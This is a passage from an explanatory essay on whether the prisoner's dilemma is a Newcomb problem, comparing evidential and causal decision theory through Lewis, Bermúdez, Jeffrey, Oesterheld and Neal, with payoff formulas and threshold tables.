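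The predictor in Newcomb's problem is reliable about both one-boxers and two-boxers, whereas Rose's expectation about Bill is reliable only if she keeps her cap. Sobel concluded that whether a prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem depends on why a prisoner expects the other to match her. Twins with the same psychology do face a Newcomb problem, because the likeness that would lead both to keep would also lead both to give.

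Lewis has a good answer to this. His measure of reliability averages the probability that the two choices match if Rose keeps and the probability that they match if she gives. Here those are 98% and 2%, so the average is 50%, no better than a coin toss. Lewis says that the two ways of deciding do not conflict in such cases and that everyone should defect. He still thinks they can be called Newcomb problems, since they meet his three conditions, but nothing important depends on the label. Sobel's example does not apply to exact copies and is best read as a warning about ordinary partners, whose choices may match for reasons unrelated to similar thinking.

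### Whether all four outcomes must be live

José Luis Bermúdez argued in 2013 that no prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem. Rose can treat Bill's choice as a prediction of hers, he said, only if she is highly confident that he is a close replica of her. But if she is that confident, she cannot take seriously the two outcomes in which only one of them cooperates. A player in a prisoner's dilemma has to take all four outcomes seriously, so Rose is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

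For ordinary partners the argument fails at the start, because Rose does not need to be highly confident that Bill will match her. *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, Gallow's review of a 2018 essay collection, describes a Newcomb problem in which the predictor is right only 60% of the time. Suppose Rose thinks Bill is 60% likely to match her in Lewis's version of the dilemma. Leaving her thousand has an expected value of $600,000, and taking it has an expected value of $401,000. The evidential and causal rules therefore disagree, even though Rose sees a 40% chance of a mismatch and all four outcomes are real possibilities for her.

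Lewis's condition requires only that the million depend on some potentially predictive process, and Bill's choice can itself be that process, even if it is not a very good one. So Lewis did not have to connect Bill's choice to the outcome of a separate predictive process. Bermúdez supposed that he did, and that only a strong likeness between the players could connect them.

Exact copies are harder for Lewis, because Rose should give almost no probability to a mismatch with a perfect duplicate. The objection then resembles Binmore's complaint about twins, and defenders can again reply that the definition of a game doesn't specify what the players believe. They can add that a chooser in Newcomb's problem who faces a nearly perfect predictor should likewise give almost no probability to getting either $1,001,000 or nothing. Two-boxers still treat those outcomes as real possibilities, and a player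 who defects against her duplicate can treat a mismatch the same way. Bermúdez's argument may show that there is something odd about cases where a match is almost certain, but the same oddity arises in both problems.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as a Newcomb problem. In his essay for the 2018 collection, Bermúdez counts a decision as one only if the causal and evidential rules lead to different choices, and he denies that this happens in real life. He thinks a realistic chooser will already have gathered the readily available evidence about what the predictor did, so she learns nothing new from her choice. Gallow expects readers to find this surprising at first, since voters seem to face such a problem at every election. If you go to the polls, that is evidence that people like you are going too, though your own vote is very unlikely to change the result. Bermúdez does not deny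 that people face this choice, only that it is a Newcomb problem.

Other contributors to the same collection use the term "Newcomb problem" in yet another way. Huw Price and Yang Liu argue that the chooser should regard her choice as causing the earlier prediction, which Lewis's second condition rules out. Whether every prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem therefore depends on the definition. Lewis's more important claim holds whichever definition is used, because if the two rules conflict for Rose when a predictor is 60% reliable, they also conflict when Bill is 60% reliable.

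### A partner who is also choosing

In 2015 Bermúdez objected that the two problems call for different kinds of reasoning. In a *parametric* choice, only the chooser's decision is open, and her surroundings fix everything else. In a *strategic* choice, two or more players each have to consider what it would be rational for the others to do. Bermúdez classed the prisoner's dilemma as strategic and Newcomb's problem as parametric. He argued that the predictor, unlike a prisoner, practically knows what the other party will do, that it doesn't really choose because the chooser's decision determines what it does, and that it has no preferences about the outcomes.

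The second of these reasons is hard to reconcile with the problem, in which the chooser's decision cannot influence the prediction. And a good record doesn't amount to knowledge, since the predictor could be wrong this time. Defenders of Lewis also suggest that the predictor has preferences, because it would rather be right than wrong. That makes it a player of sorts, but it wants its prediction to match the chooser's decision, whereas Bill would most like to keep his cap while Rose gives him hers.

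Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, makes a similar complaint. Both prisoners want to do well for themselves and can benefit by cooperating, but it is unclear what would count as benefiting the predictor. Woodward can infer at most that the predictor wants the chooser to get something but not everything, and doesn't care whether she gets a thousand or a million.

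Sobel (1991) argues in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas* that the answer depends on the version of Newcomb's problem. In some versions, the chooser and the predictor would both prefer a correct prediction of one-boxing to a correct prediction of two-boxing, even though the second outcome is the equilibrium. Only these versions are prisoner's dilemmas between the chooser and the predictor. For example, if the predictor had the payoffs of the other prisoner, the chooser would be playing the same game as a prisoner in the dilemma.

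Lewis can accept all of this, because he claims that each prisoner faces her own Newcomb problem, with the other prisoner as the predictive process, and not that the predictor is a second prisoner. Rose's winnings depend on what Bill does, so his wishes matter to her only as evidence of what he will do. The usual argument for defecting is itself parametric in Bermúdez's sense, since Rose doesn't need to know anything about Bill's reasoning to see that keeping her cap dominates.

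A player who reasons by symmetry does need to think about Bill's reasoning, and Bermúdez has found a real difference between the two problems in where the evidence comes from. Newcomb's chooser can rely on a long record of correct predictions. Rose has to judge how closely an ordinary partner's thinking resembles hers while he tries to judge the same about her, and two strangers may never settle that. If her partner is an exact copy, the problem largely disappears, because Rose knows they are alike from how the copy came to exist.

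### Games played more than once

Lewis ends his paper by replying to people who refuse to learn from "goofball cases" like Newcomb's. He says prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life", so Newcomb problems are too. Woodward objects that the common prisoner's dilemmas are repeated. Countries set trade barriers year after year, legislators keep trading support for each other's bills, and rival firms keep adjusting their prices. Always defecting is a poor policy in a long series of games, so the lesson Lewis draws from a single Newcomb problem would mislead these players.

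This is a fair criticism of Lewis's examples from life, but it doesn't undermine his argument about single games. As Nash's plan for the repeated game showed, a player in a long series can have an ordinary causal reason to cooperate. Woodward also considers a repeated Newcomb problem. If the predictor is a little better than chance, someone who leaves the thousand every time will end up richer than someone who always takes it. A two-boxer can agree, and say that she has a causal reason to leave the thousand today if doing so affects later predictions. Otherwise, she thinks she would be throwing away $1,000 in every round.

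Nozick's story involves slight repetition, since the being has predicted your choices before. Leslie (1991) imagines far more, with someone who has already faced the boxes twenty thousand times, often choosing as randomly as possible at the last moment, and has found Professor Laplace's prediction correct every time. Leslie writes that this record seems a strong reason to open only the opaque box, yet the reasons for opening both can seem as strong as ever.

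Schmidt-Petri's *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (2005) uses the hint of repetition to explain why people disagree. He accepts Lewis's comparison and applies the standard results for the prisoner's dilemma to both problems, so one should take both boxes if the game is played once, but only the opaque box if it will be repeated an indefinite number of times. Nozick's description fits either reading, so one-boxers and two-boxers may each be giving the right answer to a different question. Schmidt-Petri adds that the predictor need not be supernatural, because two players who want the most for themselves in a symmetric game will behave alike.

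The suggestion may well explain some people's intuitions, but many one-boxers would take one box even if they were sure they would never see the predictor again. It also only partly explains the predictor's success. Anyone could predict the choice if every sensible player took both boxes in a single game, but Nozick's being can tell which people will take one box and which will take two when all of them face the same choice. Repetition also does not explain why someone might cooperate with an exact copy she meets only once, because their likeness does not come from having played each other before.

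## How alike must the players be before cooperating is better news?

If Rose follows evidential decision theory, she should give Bill her cap when she thinks he is more than 75% likely to match her choice, whichever one she makes. In Lewis's version, with a thousand dollars and a million at stake, a probability above 50.05% is enough. Both figures come from a formula in Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965).

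### Jeffrey's formula

Jeffrey measured the desirability of an action by averaging over its possible outcomes. Sobel, who lets Jeffrey's theory stand for all evidential theories in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, explains that the weight on each outcome is its probability conditional on the action. If S₁, S₂ and so on are the states the rest of the world might be in, the value of an action A is

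V(A) = P(S₁ | A) × u(A, S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × u(A, S₂) + …

Here u(A, S₁) is how much the person values doing A when S₁ holds. P(S₁ | A) is the probability of S₁ and A together, divided by the probability of A. V(A) therefore measures how good the person would find the news that they had done A.

For Rose, the two states are that Bill gives and that Bill keeps. Let *x* be the probability that he gives if she gives, and *y* the probability that he gives if she keeps. With the standard payoffs:

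- Giving is worth 2*x* + 0(1 − *x*), or 2*x*.
- Keeping is worth 3*y* + 1(1 − *y*), or 1 + 2*y*.

Giving is worth more than keeping exactly when *x* − *y* is greater than 1/2, where *x* is the probability that the other player cooperates given that I cooperate, and *y* is the probability that they cooperate given that I defect. This difference is the *dependence gap*. Rose's own cap is worth 1 to her and Bill's is worth 2, so her giving is good news on balance only if the probability that Bill gives is more than 1/2 higher given that she gives than given that she keeps her cap.

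If Bill is equally likely to match Rose's choice whether she gives or keeps, with probability *m*, then *x* is *m* and *y* is 1 − *m*. The gap between them is 2*m* − 1, which is more than 1/2 when *m* is more than 3/4. Ann and Ben, whose test answers matched 80% of the time, had a gap of 0.6. If Rose and Bill were that alike, giving would be worth 1.6 to her and keeping 1.4.

Whether Rose should give depends on how much more likely Bill is to give if she gives than if she keeps, not just on how likely he is to give. Suppose he is 95% likely to give if she gives and 50% likely if she keeps. The gap is 0.45, and she should keep her cap, because keeping has an expected value of 2 and giving has 1.9. If he is instead 55% likely to give if she gives and 4% likely if she keeps, the gap is 0.51, and she should give, because giving has an expected value of 1.1 and keeping has 1.08.

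### Other payoffs

Call the temptation, reward, punishment and sucker's payoff *T*, *R*, *P* and *S*. Applying the formula as before, cooperating has the higher value when

*x*(*R* − *S*) − *y*(*T* − *P*) > *P* − *S*

If the chance of a match is the same either way, this reduces to

*m* > (*T* − *S*) / [(*T* − *S*) + (*R* − *P*)]

| Game | *T* | *R* | *P* | *S* | Chance of a match must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
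| The caps | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Hofstadter's letter, per pairing | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 71.4% |
| Lewis's boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 50.05% |

In any prisoner's dilemma, *T* − *S* is larger than *R* − *P*, so the threshold is always above 50%. It is also always below 100%. An evidential decision theorist therefore defects if her partner has at most a 50% chance of making the same choice as her, and cooperates if her partner is certain to do so.

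In the caps game and in Lewis's, defecting gains the same amount whatever the other player does, so only the size of the gap matters. It has to exceed the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit of the other player's cooperation. With a cost of a thousand and a benefit of a million, that is 0.001. Lewis states the result using average reliability, the average of *x* and 1 − *y*, which has to exceed (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. When *r* is 0.001, the threshold is his figure of 0.5005. He notes that *r* may be somewhat larger for someone who values each extra dollar less than the one before. If she values a million only a hundred times as much as a thousand, the threshold rises to 0.505.

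With Hofstadter's payoffs, the better choice depends on the probabilities themselves as well as the gap between them, because defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector. If the other player cooperates with probability 0.5 when you cooperate and 0.1 when you defect, cooperating has the higher expected payoff, 1.5 to 1.4. Raising those probabilities to 0.95 and 0.55 keeps the gap at 0.4 but makes defecting better, 3.2 to 2.85.

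### Where the probabilities could come from

Two exact copies who decide by the same deterministic process in the same circumstances must choose alike, so *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, the largest possible gap. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that small differences hardly matter as long as they don't affect the copies' reasoning. Two near-copies will still very probably choose alike if one has forgotten a childhood memory or reads the rules in a different font.

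The closest most people could come to playing against a copy is playing against themselves on another day. Wolfgang Schwarz describes such a case in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post about the philosopher Arif Ahmed's defense of evidential decision theory, *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). You take a pill that stops you forming memories for a few minutes, and then see a transparent box with $10 and an opaque one. You are told that you faced the same choice yesterday, also after a pill, and that the opaque box contains $1,000 only if you left the $10 yesterday. Schwarz thinks that, under suitable circumstances, many people would be more than 80% confident that this story was true. They would need a gap of only 0.01, since $10 is a hundredth of $1,000.

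Copies that choose partly at random are harder to assess. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* considers a language model playing against a copy of itself with the same weights (the numbers that training sets) and the same prompt, so both have effectively the same probability of cooperating. If that probability is 0.9, their random draws are independent, and each player knows all this, then *x* and *y* are both 0.9 and the gap is zero. A shared probability produces a gap only if the player is unsure of its value.

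The same goes for people with a shared upbringing or culture. If Rose already knows how common giving is in their town, her own choice adds little to her prediction of Bill's. Otherwise, she can treat her choice as a sample of what people like her do. Psychologists call the tendency to judge others by oneself the false consensus effect, but it can be a reasonable inference, as the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1990 and Ahmed also argues.

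But a sample of one is not strong evidence. Suppose Rose starts out thinking that every proportion of givers in the population, from none to all, is equally likely. If she counts her own choice as one random draw, then by the standard calculation the probability that Bill gives is 2/3 if she gives and 1/3 if she keeps. The difference of 1/3 is more than enough to make cooperating better news with Lewis's boxes, but too small with the caps.

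Rose would need some reason to expect people to be nearly unanimous. Suppose everyone is either a giver, who gives 90% of the time, or a keeper, who gives 10% of the time. Rose is sure that she and Bill are the same type, but has no idea which. Then *x* is 0.82 and *y* is 0.18, and the gap of 0.64 is large enough. Hofstadter's argument provides such a reason, because he expects reasoning to lead all rational players to the same answer.

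### What a player already knows about herself

Nozick's would-be academic is a problem for evidential decision theory, which seems to recommend that he choose baseball to avoid bad news about his genes. In the early 1980s the philosopher Ellery Eells defended the theory by asking how the gene leads people into scholarship. Presumably it makes them want to be scholars. The man can feel that wish, or "tickle", before he chooses, and the wish is already evidence that he has the gene. Once he has taken it into account, he learns nothing more about his father from becoming an academic, and the theory permits him to do what he prefers.

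The tickle defense helps evidential decision theory handle cases of inherited disease, but it can also undermine the evidential case for cooperating. Suppose Rose examines her feelings and finds that she is a giver. She now knows that Bill is a giver too, and that he is 90% likely to give whatever she does, so the gap falls from 0.64 to zero. By her own theory she should then keep her cap, because keeping it has an expected value of 2.8 and giving it has an expected value of 1.8. The gap is also zero if she finds that she is a keeper. More generally, a player who already knows every inclination and reason she shares with her partner learns nothing more about him from her own choice.

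Ahmed accepts the tickle defense for the medical cases but thinks it doesn't work for some prisoner's dilemmas. Rose and Bill may have similar ways of reasoning from their wishes to a decision, as well as similar wishes. Rose can't observe her conclusion until she has finished reasoning, so it can still be news about Bill's. She doesn't have to be sure that they reason alike. If she thinks there is a probability *q* that Bill reasons exactly as she does, and that otherwise his choice is unrelated to hers, then the gap is *q*. For cooperating to be better news, *q* has to be above 1/2 for the caps but only above 1/1000 for Lewis's boxes, so Ahmed's reply is far more convincing when the other player's cooperation is worth much more than what one gives up by cooperating.

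A likeness that affects only what happens after the players decide is less useful as evidence. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested a gene that affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Ahmed replies that a person with such a gene chooses only whether to *try* to smoke, and that trying is no evidence of the gene. By the same argument, if Rose and Bill were alike only in how well they carried out their decisions, her decision to give would be no evidence of what he decided.

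One can also preserve the gap by denying that Rose knows her own inclinations. Schwarz sees no reason a rational person must know what she wants. Decision theory requires her to choose the act that is best by her actual beliefs and desires, and she could do that even if she couldn't report them. Ahmed suggests that she would discover her desires while deliberating, as she became confident of what she would do. Schwarz answers that the act stops being news only when she is certain she will do it, and by then she has made up her mind.

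But if people can lack this self-knowledge, the medical cases become a problem again. Schwarz imagines a gene that causes cancer and, separately, a craving so strong that carriers would rather smoke and have cancer than have neither. You don't have the gene, but you don't know that. You would slightly prefer to smoke. Refraining would be excellent news, so under evidential decision theory you should refrain, although smoking would do you no harm. Schwarz is not fully convinced that the case is coherent. If it is, anyone who defends cooperation by saying that Rose can't detect her own inclinations must also accept that you should refrain.

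Oesterheld offers a way to distinguish the two kinds of case. He discusses a gene that inclines people to chew gum and also causes throat abscesses, which chewing gum helps prevent. If someone gives up gum because she has read about the gene and applied evidential decision theory, her choice results from that reasoning and is little evidence about her genes. Likewise, a wet lawn is no sign of rain if one knows that the sprinkler has been on. Bill, unlike a gene, may be reasoning the same way as Rose. If she gives because of a calculation based on how alike they are, that is evidence that he will give too, provided he is making the same calculation.

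Ahmed's larger aim is to show that evidential decision theory, which doesn't use facts about causes, never gives clearly bad advice in a realistic case. According to Schwarz, he dismisses most of the proposed counterexamples and accepts only versions of the prisoner's dilemma as realistic Newcomb problems, where neither answer is obviously wrong. Ahmed also denies that dominance settles the matter. A student might reason that she will either pass or fail, and that either way she would rather not have studied. Everyone agrees that this is a bad argument, but causal decision theorists say it fails because studying affects whether she passes, while Ahmed says it fails because studying is evidence that she will pass. On his view, dominance has no force for Rose either if her choice is evidence about Bill's. The student's case can't decide between the two explanations, since studying is both a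 cause of passing and evidence of it. Causal decision theorists can therefore still hold that dominance applies to Rose, because even if her choice is evidence about Bill's, it doesn't affect his.

### Many players who are only slightly alike

A small gap can be enough if there are many other players. In Oesterheld's version of Hofstadter's experiment, each of twenty people can either add $2 to everyone else's payoff or add $5 to her own. If the probability that each of the others cooperates is higher by *g* when she cooperates than when she defects, she can expect $38*g* more from the others if she cooperates, but she gives up $5. She should therefore cooperate if *g* is more than 5/38, or about 0.13. If the others are as likely to match her when she cooperates as when she defects, each has to be only about 57% likely to match her.

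Elections involve far larger numbers. In *An evidential decision theory of turnout* (1991), the political scientist Robert Grafstein argued that the correlation between a voter and others in her group can make voting rational, even if her own vote is unlikely to be decisive. Suppose a candidate has a million supporters, and each of the others is 0.1 percentage points more likely to vote if one particular supporter votes. That supporter should expect about a thousand more votes for her candidate if she votes than if she stays home.

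Whether those votes matter depends on how close the election is and on who resembles her. If the other candidate's supporters resemble her just as much, her voting is also evidence of a thousand more votes for that candidate.

Grafstein's argument also requires the voter to act in character. He compares it to finding a colleague by taking the path he himself likes best between the colleague's home and office, which works because their tastes are so similar. It would fail if he took a path he disliked in the hope of meeting the colleague there. Likewise, a person who votes only to receive good news about her group may no longer be representative of it. Grafstein answers that acting out of character can't be a person's expected, rational behavior. That answer preserves the correlation between her choice and her group's, but makes it harder to see how the argument could persuade a habitual non-voter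 to vote.

Players also usually have better evidence than their own choice about what others will do. *'Rationality' of voting in elections* points out that, by election day, people have already seen how many similar voters turned out in the past, so their own decision adds much less evidence. Oesterheld illustrates this with a postal worker who can predict the replies in the twenty-player game almost perfectly. She tells a player that eighteen of the nineteen others will defect. If the player trusts her, the gap nearly disappears and the player should defect. If every player hears such a forecast, nearly all of them defect, and they end up with less money than they would have without it.

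Oesterheld thinks that people on Earth usually know too much about one another for their own choices to be important evidence about what others will do. He therefore applies the argument to beings they can know nothing about directly. If the universe is large enough, or is one of many, it probably contains a vast number of distant agents, some of whom reason as we do but have different values. These agents can't affect one another's choices. But each can sometimes do a lot for what others value while giving up little of what she values herself. If she does, that is evidence that others are doing the same. Oesterheld called this multiverse-wide superrationality. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* now calls it evidential cooperation in large worlds, and lists work on it up to 2025, though the center no longer treats it as a priority.

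Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents are not correlated with us at all. If, to use illustrative numbers, a billion others are correlated with us and our cooperation makes each of them 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, we should expect 10 million more cooperators.

His calculation of what this is worth starts with *n* agents whose choices match perfectly. Each can add *b* to what she herself values, or pick *k* others at random and add *B* to what each of them values. If all of them help others, each receives help from *n* × *k*/*n* = *k* agents on average, so helping is better when *kB* is more than *b*. If the gap is only 0.01, the expected gain falls to *kB*/100. The number of agents doesn't affect either result, because in a larger group each helper is less likely to pick any particular agent.

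Large numbers make up for a weak correlation only if many agents share the same values, so that one act helps all of them. Suppose a billion agents are split equally among a thousand sets of values. Helping adds *B* to one set picked at random, while working directly for one's own values adds *b* to them. If an agent helps, she should expect 10 million more helpers, about 10,000 of whom will benefit her values. She should also expect about 10,000 fewer of the million agents who share her values to work for them directly, and she won't do so herself. Helping is better if 10,000*B* is more than 10,001*b*, which means *B* must be more than 0.01% larger than *b*.

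The extension therefore assumes a great deal about distant agents. They have to exist in large numbers and reason alike about cooperating even when their values differ. They also have to care about what happens in our part of the universe, and we need some idea of what they value. Finally, each additional benefit has to be worth something to them. This fails for someone who wants a theorem proved somewhere in the universe, because a second proof adds nothing.

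The correlation also has to be positive. Oesterheld thinks negative correlations are unlikely, since few agents would reason as we do and then do the opposite. They also can't be widespread. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always match. For a large group, the average correlation can be strongly positive but at most slightly negative, though one unusual agent could still be negatively correlated with most of the others. With a billion agents, even a gap of one in a million would mean a thousand more or fewer cooperators, and nobody can measure a gap that small or tell whether it is positive or negative.

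## Why do causal decision theorists defect even against an exact copy?

Causal decision theorists defect because a player has no influence over her copy and, whatever the copy does, she would be better off by 1 if she defected. They agree that her choice is excellent evidence about the copy's choice, but deny that such evidence is a reason to choose one act over another.

### Lewis's formula

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes several versions of the theory, which lead to the same choices when their background assumptions hold. Lewis's version, from 1981, relies on *dependency hypotheses*. Each of these is a complete account of how the things a person cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. If K₁, K₂ and so on are the possible hypotheses, the value of an action A is

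U(A) = P(K₁) × u(A, K₁) + P(K₂) × u(A, K₂) + …

The difference from Jeffrey's formula is in the weights. Here they are unconditional probabilities, which stay the same whichever action the person is evaluating.

Rose has two hypotheses to consider: that Bill will give whatever she does, and that he will keep whatever she does. She can dismiss the idea that he will give only if she does, because nothing she does can reach him. Let *c* be her probability that he gives. With the standard payoffs:

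- Giving is worth 2*c* + 0(1 − *c*), or 2*c*.
- Keeping is worth 3*c* + 1(1 − *c*), or 1 + 2*c*.

Keeping is worth 1 more than giving at every value of *c*, even if Bill is her exact copy. If she notices that she is leaning toward keeping and lowers *c* as a result, the values of keeping and giving fall by the same amount. Jeffrey's formula, by contrast, makes giving worth 2 and keeping worth 1 when Bill is an exact copy.

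Allan Gibbard and William Harper's 1978 version uses the probability that Bill *would* give if Rose gave. Since Rose can't influence Bill, this equals the probability that he gives, so the answer is the same. The encyclopedia describes cooperating with a psychological twin as "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a good sign that the twin will cooperate but does nothing to cause the twin to do so.

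### Managing the news

Lewis complained that evidential decision theory commends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Someone manages the news when she does something because she would be glad to learn she had done it, even though the good news is about something she can't control. On this view, Rose gives up a cap worth 1 to her in exchange for a more favorable belief about what Bill is doing.

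Causal decision theorists don't accuse Rose of deceiving herself, because if she gives, she should raise her estimate of the chance that Bill gives too. Her case differs from that of a voter who hopes her candidate won yesterday's election and refuses to open the newspaper. Refusing can't improve the candidate's chances, and if the voter is rational, it won't change her estimate of them either. Causal decision theorists think that even a well-founded expectation like Rose's is not a good enough reason to give.

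In *The causal decision theorist's guide to managing the news*, Gallow (2020) writes that one kind of news an action can bring is that you are in a good world. Rose gets this kind of news from giving, because she learns that she is probably in the world where Bill gives. But in that world she could have had 3 by keeping her cap.

### A copy with the same program

Opponents of causal decision theory reply with a case in which the other player is a perfect copy. An artificial agent runs on a deterministic program, so the same inputs always lead to the same action. Someone copies it, puts the two agents in identical rooms too far apart for any signal to pass between them before they choose, and gives them the same inputs. Each can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself, and each cares only about how much money it gets.

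Everything the two agents do will match. An agent can get a message onto the other's distant whiteboard just by writing it on its own. If one tries an elaborate mental trick to break the pattern, the other tries the same trick at the same moment. Opponents of causal decision theory conclude that the only possible outcomes for an agent are a million if it cooperates and a thousand if it defects, and that it would be crazy to take the thousand.

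They also object to the numbers in the causal calculation. If the agent starts out 99% sure that its copy will defect, cooperating is worth $10,000 and defecting is worth $11,000 under the causal formula. But the agent knows that it will receive a million dollars if it cooperates, so it should not expect $10,000.

Causal decision theorists can answer that the formula compares what the agent would get from each action, given whatever the copy is going to do, rather than forecasting the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about a completely reliable predictor. Someone who takes one box is certain to get the million, but she would still have done better by taking both.

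The two sides understand "would" differently. Suppose both copies have defected. One can argue that if one copy had cooperated, their shared program must have been different, so the other would have cooperated too. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, calls such reasoning *back-tracking*, because it runs from a change in the present to a change in the past, and he doesn't find it persuasive. On the ordinary reading of "would", everything outside the first copy's influence stays as it was, so the other copy would still have defected and the first would have got nothing.

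Determinism makes the ordinary reading harder to apply. The program and the inputs already settled that this agent would defect, so it can't cooperate if both stay fixed. To consider what would happen if it cooperated, one has to imagine a break somewhere between the program and the action. Causal decision theorists put the break at this agent's own action and leave the copy's action unchanged. Opponents ask why the program should produce "cooperate" in one room and still produce "defect" in the other. In functional decision theory, a rival to both causal and evidential decision theory, the break comes at the output of the shared program, so both actions change together.

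Causal decision theorists imagine a different act while holding everything before it fixed. This is consistent and suits everyday decisions. When a driver wonders what would have happened if she had turned left, she doesn't imagine having had a different upbringing. But logic doesn't require holding the past fixed, and doing so looks most artificial with two runs of one program, where it means imagining that one run's output changes while the other's stays the same.

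Binmore points out that Rose can infer what a rational partner will do only if she reasons well herself. A perfect copy also avoids this problem, because it makes the same mistakes she does. As Lewis notes, partners can also be alike because they are prone to the same sorts of irrationality. If Rose's partner were merely similar, their passing whims would soon stop matching, though the two might still make the same decision about the money.

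### Why the defectors are not rich

Two copies who cooperate do better than two who defect, just as most one-boxers leave with a million and most two-boxers with a thousand. One-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so smart. Lewis answers that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. Their opaque boxes were already empty, because the "riches were reserved for the irrational". He prefers to say the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since taking one box doesn't cause the reward.

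Lewis wondered whether everyone could at least agree that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich, whatever rationality turns out to be. He found that one-boxers need not agree. A predictor might announce that he will leave a million only for people he expects to choose irrationally by evidential standards. Every way of classifying the choices then leads to a contradiction. If leaving the thousand is irrational, people who leave it can expect a million, so leaving it is rational. If taking the thousand is irrational, people who take it can expect a million on top of it, so taking it is rational. If neither choice is irrational, he never leaves a million, so leaving the thousand is irrational.

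Such a predictor is impossible, so evidential decision theorists never have to expect, when they choose, that the rational choice will leave them poorer. They can keep treating riches as a sign of rationality, and causal decision theorists can keep denying it. Lewis calls this a standoff, and *Richness and rationality* also concludes that the argument from riches does not settle the dispute.

Causal decision theorists want to compare people who had the same opportunities. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the argument as a dialogue between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes two. Chloe eventually concludes that the sign of rationality is creating wealth in the long run, not having it. By that measure, a player who cooperates with a cooperating copy has made herself 1 worse off, because she gets 2 and could have had 3. A player who defects against a defecting copy has gained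 1, because she gets 1 and could have had 0.

Who ends up richer can also be a causal question. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) considers how people's winnings would change if one could set which decision theory they follow. In Newcomb's problem, the answer depends on how much switching their theory changes the prediction. When $1,000 and $1 million are at stake and the predictor is accurate enough that evidential decision theorists take one box, they end up richer than causal decision theorists if switching people to evidential decision theory lowers the chance of a two-boxing prediction by more than 0.1 percentage points. If switching has no effect on the prediction, causal decision theorists end up $1,000 richer.

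For copies, the result of the same test depends on when the change is made. If someone changes an agent's theory before the agent is copied, both players change, and two cooperators each get 1 more than two defectors. If someone changes only one player after the copying, the other stays the same, and the changed player gets 1 less by cooperating than by defecting.

The causal reply fits Newcomb's problem better than it fits the twin case. Newcomb's predictor fills some people's boxes and leaves others' empty, so a two-boxer can complain that the predictor gave her a worse choice. In the twin case, nobody gives the copies a worse choice. A pair of causal decision theorists faces the same payoffs with the same information as a pair of evidential ones, but the evidential pair earns twice as much.

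A defector can still say that her circumstances were worse because her opponent defected, and that she could no more change this than the contents of the boxes in Newcomb's problem. A rule for individuals may also be correct even though pairs who follow it do badly. But her only bad luck was meeting someone who thinks exactly as she does, and there is no predictor here to blame for favoring irrational people.

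### Predicting people by type

University of Toronto statistician Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, tries to settle Newcomb's problem by working out how a predictor could really operate. Neal is responding to Bermúdez's challenge to describe a realistic version of the problem in full.

His predictor sorts people by ordinary traits, such as whether they have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 centimeters tall or have a brain larger than 1,300 cubic centimeters. To learn how each group tends to choose, it persuades a sample of people that they are already facing the real problem. Suppose 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the others belong to a group in which 55% do. If the predictor assumes everyone will choose as most of their group does, it will correctly predict 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. If it also predicts one box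 for a random 14% of the larger group, it will correctly predict 77% of each, well above the 50.05% at which the two decision theories begin to disagree.

A person's choice gives her evidence about the prediction only if she does not already know both her group and how the predictor treats that group. Few people know the size of their brains, so most would not know their group if the predictor sorted people by brain size.

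Neal thinks people in this situation should take both boxes. Their choices match the predictions because of common causes, possibly a great many. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where the predictor might use church membership, library loans or bowling scores. He argues that if you knew exactly which influences linked your choice to the prediction, you would clearly do best to take both boxes. Since that is true whatever the influences are, you should also take both when you don't know them.

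Ahmed had already rejected an argument of this form. Your choice is evidence about what is in the box before you learn about the causes, but not afterwards, so he regards these as different problems that can have different answers. Neal suspects that people resist his conclusion because they can't picture so many causes at once, which may be true of some people but doesn't address Ahmed's objection.

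Neal's *impersonal* version of the problem is more persuasive. The predictor makes the same prediction for everyone. It puts $1 million in every opaque box if most of the population would take one box, and nothing if most would take two. You know that the proportion of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, but have no idea which. If you think of yourself as typical, taking one box should make you 80% confident that one-boxers are the majority, so an evidential decision theorist takes one box. But all the opaque boxes have the same contents, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the usual objection that one-boxers end up richer doesn't apply.

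Neal argues that the prisoner's dilemma is closer to this version than to the standard one. His players are two embezzlers, Alice and Sue. Each has arranged for their employer to pay the other a million dollars, and can secretly replace that payment with a thousand dollars for herself. Sue's choice is evidence about Alice's because they are the same type of person, but it is equally good evidence about any other embezzler of that type. Even if what Alice already knew was as informative as watching 900 similar people choose, half of whom cooperated, her own choice would still change her estimate of how likely Sue is to cooperate by enough for an evidential decision theorist to cooperate.

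Suppose embezzlers from one population are paired at random. Whatever proportion of them cooperate, the cooperators make $1,000 less on average than the defectors. Neal concludes that Alice and Sue should both defect. He admits that cooperators might do better on average if there were several groups, some more cooperative than others, and everyone were paired with someone from her own group. He would still defect, because nobody can choose which group she belongs to.

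Exact copies are the extreme case of this, where each group has two people who always match. A copy of Alice is also a much better guide to Alice than to anyone else, so it provides the individual prediction that Neal finds missing from the prisoner's dilemma. His comparison is a good reason to doubt that cooperators do better among strangers of a similar type, but a much weaker reason to defect against a copy.

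### When the chooser may be a simulation

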